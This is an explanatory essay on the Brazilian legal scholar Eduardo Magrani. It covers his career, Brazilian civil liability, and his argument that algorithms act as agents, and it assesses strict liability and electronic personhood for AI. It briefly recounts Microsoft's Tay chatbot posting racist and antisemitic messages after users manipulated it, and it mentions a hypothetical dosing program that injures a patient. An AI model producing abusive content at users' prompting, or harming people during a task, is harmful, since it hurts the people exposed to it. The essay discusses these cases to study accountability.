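# Eduardo Magrani on AI liability, the agency of robots and Brazilian AI law

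## Magrani's career and the Brazilian liability law behind his work

Eduardo Magrani is a Brazilian legal scholar and lawyer who writes on connected devices, data protection, the ethics of artificial intelligence and civil liability, the branch of law that settles who must compensate whom for harm. His best-known argument is that connected devices and algorithms, which lawyers usually treat as passive tools, act in the sense that they change what people do and decide. If he is right, people, companies and machines can together cause harm that can't clearly be traced to any one person's conduct. The victim may then go without compensation, because liability depends on identifying a person whose conduct caused the harm. Magrani has been open, under certain conditions, to electronic personhood, a proposed legal status under which a highly autonomous robot could owe compensation.

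### Career

Magrani earned his law degree at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) in 2010, followed by a master's in 2014 and a doctorate in 2018, according to *Mr Eduardo Magrani*, his profile in the law firm directory Legal 500. The fullest record of his posts is *Eduardo Magrani*, an undated biography from CEDIS, a law research centre in Lisbon. From 2010 to 2017 he was a researcher and project leader at the Center for Technology & Society of the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. From 2012 to 2017 he also coordinated Creative Commons Brazil, the local arm of the organisation behind the free copyright licences. He was a fellow at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin for part of 2017, and a coordinator at ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, from 2017 to 2019.

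Magrani was then a senior fellow of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, in 2019 and 2020. He went on to do postdoctoral work on data protection and AI at the Technical University of Munich. Legal 500 dates this work to 2020, but CCA Law Firm, a later employer in Lisbon, dates it to 2021.

He practised law throughout. According to CCA's biography, he was founding partner of the firm Magrani & Pragmácio from 2013 to 2020. In 2020 he became a partner at Demarest Advogados, a large Brazilian firm, where he headed the privacy, technology and cybersecurity practice and the intellectual property practice. He joined CCA in April 2022, and CCA says his work includes data cases for multinational companies in the United States, Latin America and Europe. While at CCA he was seconded to Google as its regional legal counsel for Portugal. These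 posts deserve some weight when Magrani writes about how much a manufacturer or a platform should pay, but his two main books came out in 2018, before he worked at Demarest, CCA or Google.

It is unclear what Magrani does in 2026. In July 2024, CCA Law Firm still presented him as Senior Of Counsel in *Eduardo Magrani talks about the approval of the AI Act* (2024). By March 2026, the team list on the firm's website no longer included him, which suggests that he has left but does not prove it. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, now lists him as a former affiliate on its alumni page *Eduardo Magrani*.

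Some of the larger claims about Magrani's career rest on biographies of the kind that people supply about themselves. The CEDIS biography calls him a "Co-Developer" of the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that set out the rights and duties of internet users and companies in Brazil. Forum 2000's conference biography, *Eduardo Magrani*, says he "participated" in developing it. *Eduardo Magrani, Prof. Dr*, from the Berlin institute HIIG, says only that he took an active part in the discussions that led to the law, which is the safest version. FGV's technology centre ran the public consultation on the bill with the Ministry of Justice in 2009 and 2010, so Magrani, who arrived there in 2010, could well have contributed. His statement that he advised on the national AI strategies of Germany and Brazil also comes from his own biography.

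CCA's profile also wrongly credits his doctorate to the Berkman Klein Center in its opening, but its list of degrees names Nova University in Lisbon and PUC-Rio. Caitlin Mulholland, a law professor at PUC-Rio, confirms in her introduction to the published thesis, Magrani's *Entre dados e robôs* (2018), that she agreed to supervise it there.

### Main works

- *Democracia conectada* ("Connected democracy", 2014): a book on how technology could improve the democratic system, and on the obstacles.
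- *Digital Rights: Latin America and the Caribbean* (2017): a collection on internet policy in the region, with Magrani as editor.
- Magrani's *A internet das coisas* (2018) ("The internet of things"): an introduction to connected devices, their economic promise for Brazil and their risks.
- *Entre dados e robôs* ("Between data and robots", 2018): the doctoral thesis, on privacy law, consumer law and the ethics of things.
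- Magrani's *A Internet das Coisas no Brasil* (2018): a paper for the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, on the national plan for connected devices and the dangers to privacy and security.
- "New perspectives on ethics and the laws of artificial intelligence" (2019): an article in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, and the main statement of his views in English.
- *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2020): a collection on the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, with Magrani as editor.
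- *Framework for AI Ethics Committees* (2023): an FGV paper on how organisations can govern their use of AI, to which he contributed as a guest researcher, as the firm reported in CCA Law Firm's *Eduardo Magrani participates in paper on governance of AI in organisations* (2023).

The biographies differ on the publication details of Magrani's two central books. Berkman Klein Center's *Eduardo Magrani*, a course biography last updated in February 2018, dates *A internet das coisas* to 2017, but the book's title page gives 2018. CCA lists *Entre dados e robôs* under 2019, with a different publisher and subtitle, although the Konrad Adenauer Foundation had already published it in Rio in 2018.

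Magrani notes at the start of the thesis that it reuses parts of the earlier book. The earlier book also shows his close ties to policymakers. Danilo Doneda, one of the drafters of Brazil's data protection bill, wrote the preface. Maximiliano Martinhão, then president of the state telecoms company Telebras and a former government secretary for information technology policy, wrote the presentation and called the book the first of its kind in the country.

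In the thesis, Magrani discusses the Consumer Defence Code before the Marco Civil and data protection. That code and the Civil Code are the Brazilian laws that matter most for compensation.

### Fault, strict liability and the causal nexus

Under articles 186 and 927 of the Civil Code of 2002, someone seeking compensation normally has to show that another person's act or failure to act caused harm, and that the person was at fault through intent or negligence. This is called fault-based liability (*responsabilidade subjetiva*). The harm can be a broken arm, lost wages or something with no market price, such as humiliation.

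Strict liability (*responsabilidade objetiva*) does not require fault, so the person legally responsible pays for the harm even if they were careful. It still requires a causal nexus, the link between someone's conduct and the harm.

In a 1992 case, robbery victims lost their claim because that link was missing. One member of the gang that robbed them was a prisoner who had escaped many months before, and the victims sued the state of Paraná for letting him get away. Brazilian public authorities are strictly liable for the harm that their agents cause, so the victims did not have to prove that any guard was careless. But the Supreme Federal Court held that the robbery was not a direct and immediate result of the escape, and that without a causal nexus the state owed no compensation. This requirement is the most important feature of the law for Magrani's subject. Even if a legislature made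 every robotics company in Brazil strictly liable, a victim who could not link the injury to any of them could still get nothing.

A defendant can also break the causal link by showing that the victim or a third party was solely to blame, or that an unavoidable external event caused the harm. Brazilian courts have narrowed this defense by holding defendants liable when the outside event is an ordinary risk of their business. Under Precedent 479 of the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most questions of federal law, banks are liable for fraud that third parties commit in the course of banking operations. If a hacker took control of a connected robot, its maker would probably face the same argument, since hacking is a known risk of selling such machines.

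All of this requires a defendant who can owe money, and under the Civil Code only a person can. Human beings are persons from birth. Companies, associations and foundations are "legal persons", which have their own assets and can sue and be sued. A robot is legally a thing, like a car. When a thing or an animal does damage without anyone directing it, Brazilian law holds a person connected to it liable. Under article 936, for instance, the owner or keeper of an animal pays for the harm it does, unless the victim was at fault or the event was beyond anyone's control. The Code of 2002 had no equivalent article for machines that act on their own.

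### Risky activities and defective products

Two sets of rules could extend strict liability to AI. The broader one is the sole paragraph of article 927, which imposes strict liability where a statute provides for it or where the defendant's normal activity involves, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. The Code doesn't list such activities, so judges decide case by case. In 2019 the Supreme Federal Court accepted that an employer could be strictly liable under this clause in a case about a guard on an armoured cash van, because the job exposed him to a special risk. The clause can therefore cover activities that legislators could not have listed in 2002. Its application is also hard to predict, because whether running a delivery robot or a diagnostic program is risky "by its nature" remains open until a court rules.

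The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 is more exact. Article 12 makes manufacturers and importers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and article 14 makes companies strictly liable for harm from defective services. Self-employed professionals such as doctors are liable only if they are at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people can legitimately expect, given how the maker presents it, its reasonably foreseeable uses and risks, and when it went on sale. A design flaw or a missing warning can make a product defective.

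Several further rules favour the victim:

- The manufacturer has to prove that there was no defect. Its other defences are that it never put the product on the market, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame.
- Under article 17 anyone whom the product injures counts as a consumer, whether or not they bought it.
- Under article 25, if several suppliers caused the harm, each is liable for the whole of it. The victim can collect from one and leave that company to recover shares from the others.

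The Code has no express rule on defects that nobody could have known about at the time of sale, which matters for software that keeps learning afterwards. In 2020, a panel of the Superior Court of Justice held the manufacturer of Sifrol, a medicine for Parkinson's disease, liable in the case of a patient who became a compulsive gambler while taking it. The leaflet had not warned of this effect. The judges treated such unknown risks as part of the business of making medicines. A robot maker could try to argue that its case is different, but the court's reasoning is not limited to medicines.

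### A robot at a dinner party

Suppose that a family buys a robot to clear the table, and that during a dinner it swings round and breaks a guest's wrist.

If the host had switched off the collision sensor because it kept stopping the robot, the host pays under fault-based liability, which requires the guest to prove that the host was careless. The manufacturer would argue that the host alone was to blame, but that defence is weaker if the sensor was easy to turn off and the manual had no warning about it, because the product may then be defective too.

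If the sensor was on but fails to detect people in dim light, the manufacturer pays damages, however carefully it tested the robot. The guest does not need to have bought anything.

Now suppose the robot is a prototype that a start-up owns and is testing in the family's home. The start-up has a defence under article 12 because it has put nothing on the market. The guest would then argue under article 927 that testing strong, unproven machines around people is a risky activity by its nature. If the judge agreed, the start-up would have to pay without proof of fault; otherwise, the guest would have to prove negligence.

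The guest is worst off if the host was careful, the manufacturer proves the robot had no defect, and nobody was running a risky activity. This should be rare with a household robot, since most judges would think dinner guests can legitimately expect not to be hit. When it does happen, the guest bears the cost of the wrist injury. The robot cannot pay, because it is a thing and owns nothing.

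## Why Magrani treats connected devices and algorithms as agents

Magrani thinks that classing robots as mere things, as Brazilian law does, hides how much robots and algorithms now decide. In *Entre dados e robôs*, he gives the example of the dating app Tinder, whose algorithm chooses which users see each other by criteria they don't know. *New perspectives on ethics and the laws of artificial intelligence* (Magrani, 2019) makes the same case in English, starting with ordinary objects and working up to machines that learn.

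### Objects with a purpose

Magrani takes the idea of a technical artefact from the Dutch philosopher Peter Kroes. A technical artefact is an object that people design and make, with a function and a plan for its use. A wardrobe is one, but the tree trunk it was made from is not. Works of art don't count, because they have no practical function.

An artefact's function and plan of use reflect what its makers wanted, and we can judge what people want as good or bad. Magrani therefore concludes that artefacts have an intrinsically moral character. He also draws on Peter-Paul Verbeek, another Dutch philosopher, who calls technologies "moral mediators" because they shape how people see the world and act in it. Verbeek gives the example of an ultrasound scan, which can reveal a disease that expectant parents would not otherwise have known about and leave them with a decision to make.

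The claim that objects are not neutral is easy to accept. If a city installs benches with armrests in the middle so that nobody can sleep on them, the benches reflect the city's values. But they have no values of their own, so Magrani needs a further argument to show that a machine is an agent.

### The aeroplane and the aviation system

Magrani draws more of his argument from the way objects work together. An aeroplane is a technical artefact within the sociotechnical system of aviation, a network of people, institutions and things that act together. Magrani calls each member of the network an actant, a term from the French sociologist Bruno Latour for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. By this definition, both the altimeter and the pilot who reads it are actants.

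Magrani would examine what each person and device involved in an aeroplane crash could control or influence. He expects the answer to be complicated, because the outcome is the sum of what all the actants did. The blame may then fall on whoever is closest. The thesis quotes M. C. Elish, a researcher at Columbia University, on the airline employee at the gate whom passengers shout at over a cancelled flight, though the employee neither caused the cancellation nor can reverse it. Elish warns that in automated systems the human operator can end up with the legal blame as well, and calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.

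Aviation is an awkward example for Magrani, though, because investigators often work out why an aeroplane crashed despite the number of people and parts involved. They can do this because aircraft carry flight recorders and airlines keep maintenance records. Tracing a cause depends heavily on the evidence people kept, so a complex AI system with good logs could be easier to investigate than a simple one without them.

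Magrani also borrows from Karen Barad, an American physicist and philosopher. Barad uses the term "intra-action" to mean that things become what they are through their relations, rather than existing as separate units that then interact. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a sum, since you can only add up contributions that you can tell apart. Magrani's legal argument works better without Barad, because he wants to divide liability according to each participant's sphere of control, which also requires separate participants.

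### Ranking things by their influence

Latour puts all actants on the same level. Magrani thinks this was progress in philosophy but is of little use to lawyers. A door has far less influence on a person than a device that uses deep learning, a technique in which layers of simple computing units learn patterns from data. He would therefore vary the moral status and level of liability given to things according to their capacity to act and to influence others.

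Learning systems rank high because they are hard to predict. Magrani calls chairs and cups "domesticated" because people have lived with them long enough to know their risks, but intelligent robots and algorithms are not domesticated yet.

But influence and unpredictability are different things. A speed camera is predictable but strongly influences drivers, while a faulty toaster is unpredictable but influences almost no one. A new medicine is not domesticated either, but nobody would call it an agent. In 2019 Magrani turned to a more exact scale by the Israeli researcher Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, which runs from a robot vacuum cleaner to a robot doctor. Her questions include whether the machine chooses its own sources of information and whether it replaces a professional in a complex field. This is a better test because it is about what the machine decides for itself.

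### Tay

Magrani's main example of an unpredictable machine is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was supposed to learn how people talk by talking to them. In less than a day it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft switched it off. The company blamed users who had exploited a vulnerability.

Magrani rejects that excuse. He follows the computer ethicists Marty Wolf, Keith Miller and Frances Grodzinsky, who argued that such a system by nature produces surprises, so its makers had to plan for them. Developers should test an unpredictable program in a controlled environment before releasing it to the public. They should then watch it closely, especially in the first 24 hours, and tell users how it might go wrong.

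This is sensible advice, but it weakens Tay as an example of machine agency. Wolf and his colleagues called their paper "Why We Should Have Seen That Coming". Anyone who knew Twitter could have predicted that some users would try to make Tay say vile things, even if nobody could have predicted its exact words. In some of the worst posts, Tay was repeating what users had told it to repeat. The case looks much more like carelessness by a company than a machine acting of its own will.

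Some of his other examples are weaker. In the thesis, Magrani reports that Google's translation system had invented its own language, and that Facebook shut down two negotiating bots, Bob and Alice, after they began using phrases that humans couldn't understand. Newspapers made both stories sound stranger than they were. Google's researchers had found signs that their system represented sentences with similar meanings in similar ways across languages. Facebook's researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the bots using normal English. Magrani left both stories out of the 2019 article.

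Magrani wrote all this before ChatGPT was released. AI agents can now write and run software for hours with little supervision. They are a much better example than Tay of what he described, a machine that develops its own way of acting.

### Is a machine that influences people a moral agent?

At the end of the 2019 article, Magrani asks readers to think of intelligent things "not as mere tools but as moral machines". This is the weakest step in his argument. A speed bump changes how people drive and a drought can change how they vote, but nobody holds either responsible. We usually call someone a moral agent if they can understand reasons for acting and deserve blame when they ignore them. A machine doesn't gain that ability by influencing people. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers matter morally because they carry their designers' intentions, but that they are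 not moral agents because they have no intentions of their own. Everything Magrani takes from Kroes and Verbeek is consistent with her view.

Magrani partly concedes the point, saying that a robot's emotions might be no more genuine than those of an actor in a play. In the thesis he also mentions the dispute over whether a moral agent needs consciousness or free will, but he doesn't take a side.

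Magrani's best available reply is that the law does not need an answer. A company has no feelings, yet it can sign contracts and owe damages. In a footnote, Magrani says that recognising an AI as a "centre of interests" would be enough to give it at least some rights. His idea of a moral machine is also sometimes modest. He cites Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who want engineers to program robots with some capacity for moral decisions, for our safety. A care robot that stops when a patient cries out in pain would be a step towards that, whether or not it is conscious.

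I think this reply succeeds, but it barely needs the word "agent". The point that matters for liability is that a machine's behaviour can be hard to predict and trace, and Johnson could agree with that. Calling an AI system an agent also makes it a more convincing excuse for people's bad decisions. The thesis quotes a warning from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that a bureaucrat would much rather blame an AI system for a bad decision than take responsibility for it.

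### Connected devices and personal data

In *A internet das coisas*, Magrani weighs the convenience of connected devices against the risks to privacy, security and ultimately democracy. A wristband can send your friends the distance you walked, and a sensor can alert a farmer that a cow is pregnant. *Proteção de dados pessoais na Rede*, a review of the book (Spadaccini de Teffé, 2018), lists refrigerators, clothes and vibrators among the things people now connect to the internet.

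Such devices make consent difficult. The owner of a smart speaker may have accepted its terms, but a dinner guest has not. In her introduction to the thesis, Caitlin Mulholland asks whether people would give up data protection for convenience. Magrani doubts that everyone understands what is good for them, and wants the state and others to equip people for the debate. He also values rules that limit what companies can do with data, and singles out three principles in the 2016 bill that contributed to the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law: companies should have a specific and legitimate purpose for using data, use it in ways that fit that purpose, and use no more than they need. Under these principles, a smart light bulb should not access your contact list, even if you clicked "accept".

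Magrani also looks beyond the single device when he discusses security. He describes a proposal for groups of aircraft to check each other's transmissions so that they could reject a false signal from a hacker.

Algorithms depend on data. Magrani cites the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who calls them "inert" until someone pairs them with a database. This is an odd description of an agent, but it supports the view that lawmakers can govern an algorithm partly by governing the data people feed into it.

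Magrani called the LGPD a "positive and necessary" step and praised the public debate behind it, which included 1,800 comments on a draft in 2015. His main complaint was about enforcement. When President Michel Temer signed the law in August 2018, he vetoed the articles that created a data protection authority, which many of the law's protections depended on. Temer created an authority by decree that December but placed it inside the presidency. Magrani had quoted two colleagues who argued that such a body should be independent because it might have to monitor the state. The authority became an autonomous agency in 2022.

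Under Article 20 of the LGPD, you can ask for a review of an automated decision, such as a bank's software refusing you a loan without human involvement. The 2018 text guaranteed review by a human being. Temer's decree removed that guarantee, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. The law therefore doesn't expressly stop a bank from using a second program to check the first, which makes the right to review a much weaker tool for governing algorithms. In his thesis, which came out before these changes, Magrani cites Danilo Doneda and Virgilio Almeida, who count the right to human review among the tools that data protection law offers for this purpose.

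Magrani was less careful about European law when he wrote in the thesis that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right to an explanation of any algorithmic decision. That is too broad, since the relevant rules mainly cover fully automated decisions with serious effects. Scholars also disagreed about whether the rules included such a right, and in 2019 Magrani referred only to a "debate" about it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed a right to an explanation in 2025, in a case about an automated credit check in Austria.

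### Elections and disinformation

Magrani wrote about algorithms and democracy before he wrote about robots. In *Democracia conectada* (2014) he described the "filter bubble" as a kind of invisible editing, in which companies such as Google and Facebook use algorithms to tailor what each person sees online. His worry comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom democracy needs a public sphere where citizens form their opinions by giving each other reasons. The filter bubble hinders this because people can't answer arguments they never see. IRIS's *Fake news, bots, filters and other threats to Brazilian democracy*, an article from the 2018 election year that cites Magrani, adds that people may become less tolerant when they meet fewer opposing views.

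In their 2019 paper *The Public Sphere (Forged) In the Era of Fake News*, Magrani and De Oliviera apply these ideas to the election Bolsonaro won in 2018. They argue that fake news and deepfakes mislead voters about candidates, that bots make opinions look more popular than they are, and that filter bubbles make these problems worse. They conclude that the electoral process is "hackable".

Their evidence, a literature review and polls of how people intended to vote, isn't enough to support that conclusion. A candidate's five-point gain in a week of polling doesn't show whether the new supporters saw a false story, believed it and changed their minds because of it. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the story. Elsewhere, Magrani and De Oliviera more carefully describe a "great potential" to affect the vote that nobody has yet fully explored.

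The filter bubble also doesn't describe Brazil in 2018 well. Much of the concern about disinformation that year was about WhatsApp, which showed messages in the order they arrived, without an algorithm to rank them. People forwarded false stories to their relatives, and marketing firms sent messages in bulk. In 2021, the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections, declined to remove Bolsonaro from office over the bulk messages because it did not have enough proof of what they said or how much they had affected the election.

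Brazil's rules have become much stricter since. In February 2024 the electoral court banned deepfakes in campaigns and told campaigns to label other AI-generated material. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose the candidacy or the seat. In June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court struck down part of article 19 of the Marco Civil. Under that article, platforms generally owed compensation for users' posts only if they had disobeyed a court order to remove them. Courts will now presume that a platform is liable for illegal content in paid advertisements or in posts that bot networks spread, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time. The judges left the special rules for elections in place. Both courts placed the duties on candidates and companies and did not treat bots or deepfakes as agents.

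### Law as meta-technology

Magrani's remedy starts from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's slogan "code is law". Lessig meant that the design of software controls what people do, much as laws and prices do. Magrani stresses that laws set out what people ought to do, and people can still break them, argue about them or challenge them in court, whereas software often just determines what people can and can't do. If a platform automatically deletes a lawful post, the person who wrote it may never find out why.

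He does not want to stop companies from shaping behaviour through design, which would be impossible. He wants the law to decide the terms. Law is itself a technique for guiding behaviour, and it can guide the people who make other technologies, so he calls it a "meta-technology". In practice, legislators would require engineers to build privacy, security and ethics into a product from the start. He gives several examples:

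- Toyota and Hino developed a device that measures the alcohol on a driver's breath and can stop the vehicle from starting.
- A drone could be unable to film the windows of people's homes.
- A "smart gun" fires only when it recognises its owner's fingerprint or other biometric data.
- Amazon gave its voice assistant Alexa a feature that encourages children to say "please" and "thank you".

The main problem with the idea is that it imposes the same choice between "can" and "can't" that Magrani dislikes in software. A driver whose car won't start may be taking an injured child to hospital, and a police officer or a judge could make an exception where the device can't. Magrani admits that such designs raise fair questions about paternalism, but he argues that they are legitimate if they come out of a broad public debate. Such a debate does distinguish them from a rule that a company makes in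 private, but it doesn't help the driver. Magrani also accepts that much of the public knows little about engineering and that democratic deliberation has failed before.

In a footnote to the 2019 article, Magrani makes engineers responsible for the values in a product's design, its function and its instructions for use. He considers whatever "escapes" from these to be outside their control. This works for a drone, whose maker can block the camera and test the result, but it works badly for a system that keeps learning after its release, because much of its behaviour escapes from the original design. If we took the footnote literally, engineers would owe the least care where the risk is greatest. Magrani's view of Tay is better, because it requires engineers who know that a system will surprise them to test it, limit it and keep watching it.

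Magrani doesn't say how much of this is enough. The thesis lists questions for society to debate, such as whether a technology's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, whether more efficient alternatives exist and whether people took on the risk voluntarily, but it doesn't explain how to weigh the answers against each other. An engineer who has tested a chatbot for a month can't learn from him whether to test it for another month. Existing law has the same weakness. Article 46 of the LGPD requires companies to protect personal data from the design stage onwards, but it largely leaves the choice of measures to them and leaves the minimum technical standards to the data protection authority.

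## Who pays when an autonomous system causes harm

No law can say exactly how much testing is enough, so some AI systems will hurt people even though their makers were careful. Magrani fears that the victims will often bear the loss. In the thesis he calls this "distributed irresponsibility". Many people, companies and machines contribute to the harm, the victim can't show a causal link between it and the conduct of any one of them, and nobody compensates the victim. The term is his, but he notes in the 2019 article that other writers call the problem the "problem of the many hands" or the "accountability gap".

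### Why the victim may be unable to prove the case

Suppose a hospital buys a program that sets each patient's dose of a blood thinner. One company trained the program, another makes the sensor that supplies its readings, and the hospital connects the program to its own records. The program keeps learning from the hospital's patients. After six months, it sets a dose far too high, and a patient bleeds internally.

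The patient could try to prove that the program was defective, but her expert may find no mistake, because no programmer wrote a rule that produced this dose. The developer can also argue that the program was sound when the hospital bought it and later learned the error from the hospital's records. Magrani stresses both difficulties, which he takes from an article by the lawyer Paulius Čerka and colleagues. To establish causation, the patient would have to show whether the overdose was caused by the developer, the sensor maker, the hospital or all three together.

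Caitlin Mulholland, who supervised Magrani's thesis, had already proposed that when one member of a group caused harm but nobody can tell which, the court should presume a causal link to the whole group. The victim would then only have to prove that the group's activity caused the harm. Magrani accepts that this would settle many cases, but doubts that it would be fair when people, institutions and machines all contributed to the harm.

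That worry is about fairness among the defendants and doesn't show that the patient would go unpaid. A court could hold all three liable for the whole amount, as the Consumer Defence Code already does when several suppliers cause the same harm, and let them divide the bill afterwards. Magrani suggests shared liability, with each participant's part depending on what they could control and influence. This would work well between companies, but if the patient had to work out each company's share before anyone paid her, it would recreate the problem it was supposed to solve.

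### The rules Magrani compares

The simplest option is to treat the machine as a tool with no will of its own, so that the person it operates for is responsible for whatever it does. Magrani attributes this rule to Article 12 of the UN convention on electronic contracts, but the article provides only that a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did. The broader principle comes from the UN's explanatory note, which concerns computer-generated messages, not injuries. According to the note, the article should not be used to make a computer a subject of rights and obligations.

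Another option compares the machine to a child or an animal, so that its producer, its programmers or the users who "trained" it would pay. In the thesis, Magrani objects that machines now train themselves, citing AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and within four hours could beat Stockfish, the best chess program until then. But self-learning weakens the analogy less than he thinks. The owner of a dog pays for a bite because they keep the dog, even if it learned to bite by itself.

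Negligence depends on whether the programmer or user could have foreseen the harm. George S. Cole, whose 1990 article Magrani follows closely, thought negligence the most workable rule while the field was young. Cole saw more promise in malpractice, the liability of professionals who fall below the standards of their profession, but programming was not officially a profession then. Magrani answers that it is now. Brazil still doesn't require programmers to have a licence, though, and no professional body sets a standard of care for them as one does for doctors. Without such a standard, a victim will struggle to prove malpractice.

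Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but Cole's version requires that the product reach the victim without substantial change. A program that keeps learning may not meet that requirement. The patient would do better in Brazil, where the manufacturer has to prove the product had no defect, but she would still have to link her injury to the product.

Magrani himself favors strict liability. He argued for it in a 2019 book chapter with Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola, which Ribeiro (2022) quotes in a dissertation on AI and civil liability. The three start from the practical question of which system best protects people and their property. They conclude that, because AI is so complex, strict liability is more suitable and would protect the victim better.

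Ribeiro doubts that one liability regime can fit every use of AI, since the risks differ so much. This is a fair point about the people who use AI systems, because a shop that uses a program to sort its emails is not running a dangerous business. It is less persuasive about manufacturers, who are already strictly liable for defects in products as different as toasters and cars.

### What strict liability changes

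This example uses invented numbers and is not Magrani's. An accident with a delivery robot would cost the victim R$100,000, and the risk of one is 2% a year. If the operator spends R$1,000 on better sensors, the risk falls to 0.5%. The expected annual loss drops from R$2,000 to R$500, so the sensors are worth buying.

| | Operator's expected cost without sensors | Operator's expected cost with sensors | Victim's expected loss with sensors |
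|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | R$2,000 | R$1,500 | R$0 |
| Negligence | R$2,000 | R$1,000 | R$500 |

If courts treat skipping the sensors as negligent, strict liability and negligence both make the operator buy them. The operator bears the remaining R$500 under strict liability, while the victim bears it under negligence. Magrani takes this reasoning from the American economist Steven Shavell. He adds that negligence gives victims more reason to protect themselves. That may matter for a pedestrian who could look up from a phone, but the hospital patient can do nothing about her dose.

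The R$500 also affects whether the operator uses the robot at all. If the robot earns R$1,200 a year before these costs, it is profitable under negligence only because the victim bears part of the risk. Under strict liability it loses money, so the operator would not use it. Ribeiro attributes a similar argument to Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who would make owners or users strictly liable so that they use AI only when its benefits exceed its social costs.

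But this assumes that victims can prove who caused the accident. If only half of them can, an operator without sensors expects to pay R$1,000 in compensation under strict liability. With sensors, it pays R$1,000 for the equipment and expects to pay R$250 in compensation, so going without sensors is cheaper. Strict liability therefore does little about distributed irresponsibility unless the law also makes the causal nexus easier to prove.

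### From the Roomba to the robot doctor

Magrani expects the right liability rule to change as machines become more independent. He takes his scale of independence from Karni Chagal-Feferkorn, and it uses the American military strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A machine observes by collecting information, orients itself by analysing it, then decides what to do and does it. Chagal-Feferkorn compares a Roomba vacuum cleaner, an autopilot, an autonomous car and a robot doctor. Magrani argues that the more stages a machine handles, the less its manufacturer can predict its decisions and the less it resembles an ordinary product.

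Some questions on the scale measure danger instead of independence, such as whether the machine makes life-and-death decisions and whether it must decide in real time. An airbag meets both criteria, but it is clearly a product.

For now, Magrani would make the manufacturer pay, as consumer law does. He thinks consumer law may no longer work if robots come to gather information, analyse it, choose a plan and carry it out independently of people. He would then consider insurance, compensation funds, rights for robots and eventually electronic personhood. In 2019 he placed this in the future. Software agents in 2026 already handle all four stages, so doing so is no longer much of a threshold for electronic personhood.

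Magrani's view that human responsibility decreases as a machine's decisions become more independent fits badly with his preference for strict liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays even if it was careful, because it sells a risky product and can reduce the risk or insure against it more easily than the victim can. This reasoning applies even when the manufacturer didn't control the decision that caused the harm. If the machine becomes harder to predict, that is a reason to keep the rule.

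Magrani says that the manufacturer of a robot doctor could program it to consult a human whenever its certainty fell below a set level, but that setting such a level would increase the manufacturer's responsibility. A company could then reduce its liability by leaving the safeguard out. It would be better to treat the missing safeguard as a defect.

Magrani could reply that he proposes strict liability for today's machines and predicts that responsibility will recede with later ones. In a footnote, he also says that companies would pay for the funds he has in mind, through a fee when a robot goes on the market or regular contributions during its life. This reduces the conflict, but a maker of dangerous robots might pay the same fee as a maker of safe ones.

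### Electronic personhood

The idea of an electronic person comes from a European Parliament resolution of 16 February 2017. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status that would make them responsible for the damage they cause. It also proposed a register of robots, compulsory insurance and compensation funds. These were Parliament's recommendations to the Commission, though Magrani describes them as the Commission's own. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it has never proposed one.

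In the thesis, Magrani calls the proposal interesting but says lawmakers must not rush it without a broad public debate. His position in the 2019 article is less clear. In one passage he calls the proposal a "practical and prompt response" to distributed irresponsibility. In the conclusion he writes that the reasons to justify electronic personhood "are not there yet", though Europe's recommendation should stay open for the future. In note 15 he says nothing would prevent lawmakers from granting AI systems "subjectivity" as a medium-term measure, which would help ensure that victims are compensated.

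Brazilian law offers a way to reconcile the conclusion with the note. In Brazil, a dead person's estate and a block of flats can both sue and be sued, although neither is a legal person. Magrani may have a similar status in mind for robots, where a victim could sue a robot that has some money attached to it, but the robot would not have the full status of a company. On this reading, he rejects personhood for now but would accept this more limited status sooner.

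He doesn't explain why victims need even the smaller status. The note justifies it on the ground that an AI system expresses a "centre of interests", but an injured person needs money whether or not the robot has interests. Magrani also asks how anyone could punish a robot, and answers that people could reprogram it or make it pay compensation. Engineers can reprogram a robot even if the law treats it as a thing, and the robot can pay only if someone has first given it money.

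### The case against a new person

In 2018, more than 150 experts from 14 countries signed an open letter against the European proposal. Magrani reports their view that current robots have no moral standing and should not have rights. They also objected to the comparison with companies, arguing that a company has human beings who represent and direct it.

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian law professor whom Magrani quotes at length, takes a position between the two. He wants lawmakers to consider new forms of accountability for what robots do in business, including some kind of legal agency, but would rule out full personhood for the foreseeable future. His position is close to the modest reading of note 15.

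Sergio Negri, a Brazilian law professor, makes the most useful criticism for Magrani's purposes in *Robôs como pessoas* ("Robots as people", 2020). He criticizes the European proposal rather than Magrani, but several of his points apply to both. He warns against confusing autonomy with unpredictability, since a machine under direct human control can also do something unexpected. He also thinks that people who cite companies as a model overlook what limited liability does to outsiders. A bank can negotiate better terms before it lends to a risky company, but people living below a mining company's dam can't.

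Making a robot an electronic person could have the same effect. Suppose a start-up registers its delivery robot as a person and gives it R$50,000. If the robot causes R$300,000 of harm, the victim loses R$250,000 and the start-up keeps its profits. Negri warns that the new status could hide who is really responsible and shift their risks onto the people who share a street or a ward with the robots. Lawmakers could make the start-up pay the rest, but then the victim could sue the start-up directly, without the robot being a person.

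Magrani admits that the arrangement could become a "convenient tool" for companies to escape responsibility towards users and consumers. In response, he proposes continuous ethical debate and good governance of the data that robots use, but neither would cover the missing R$250,000.

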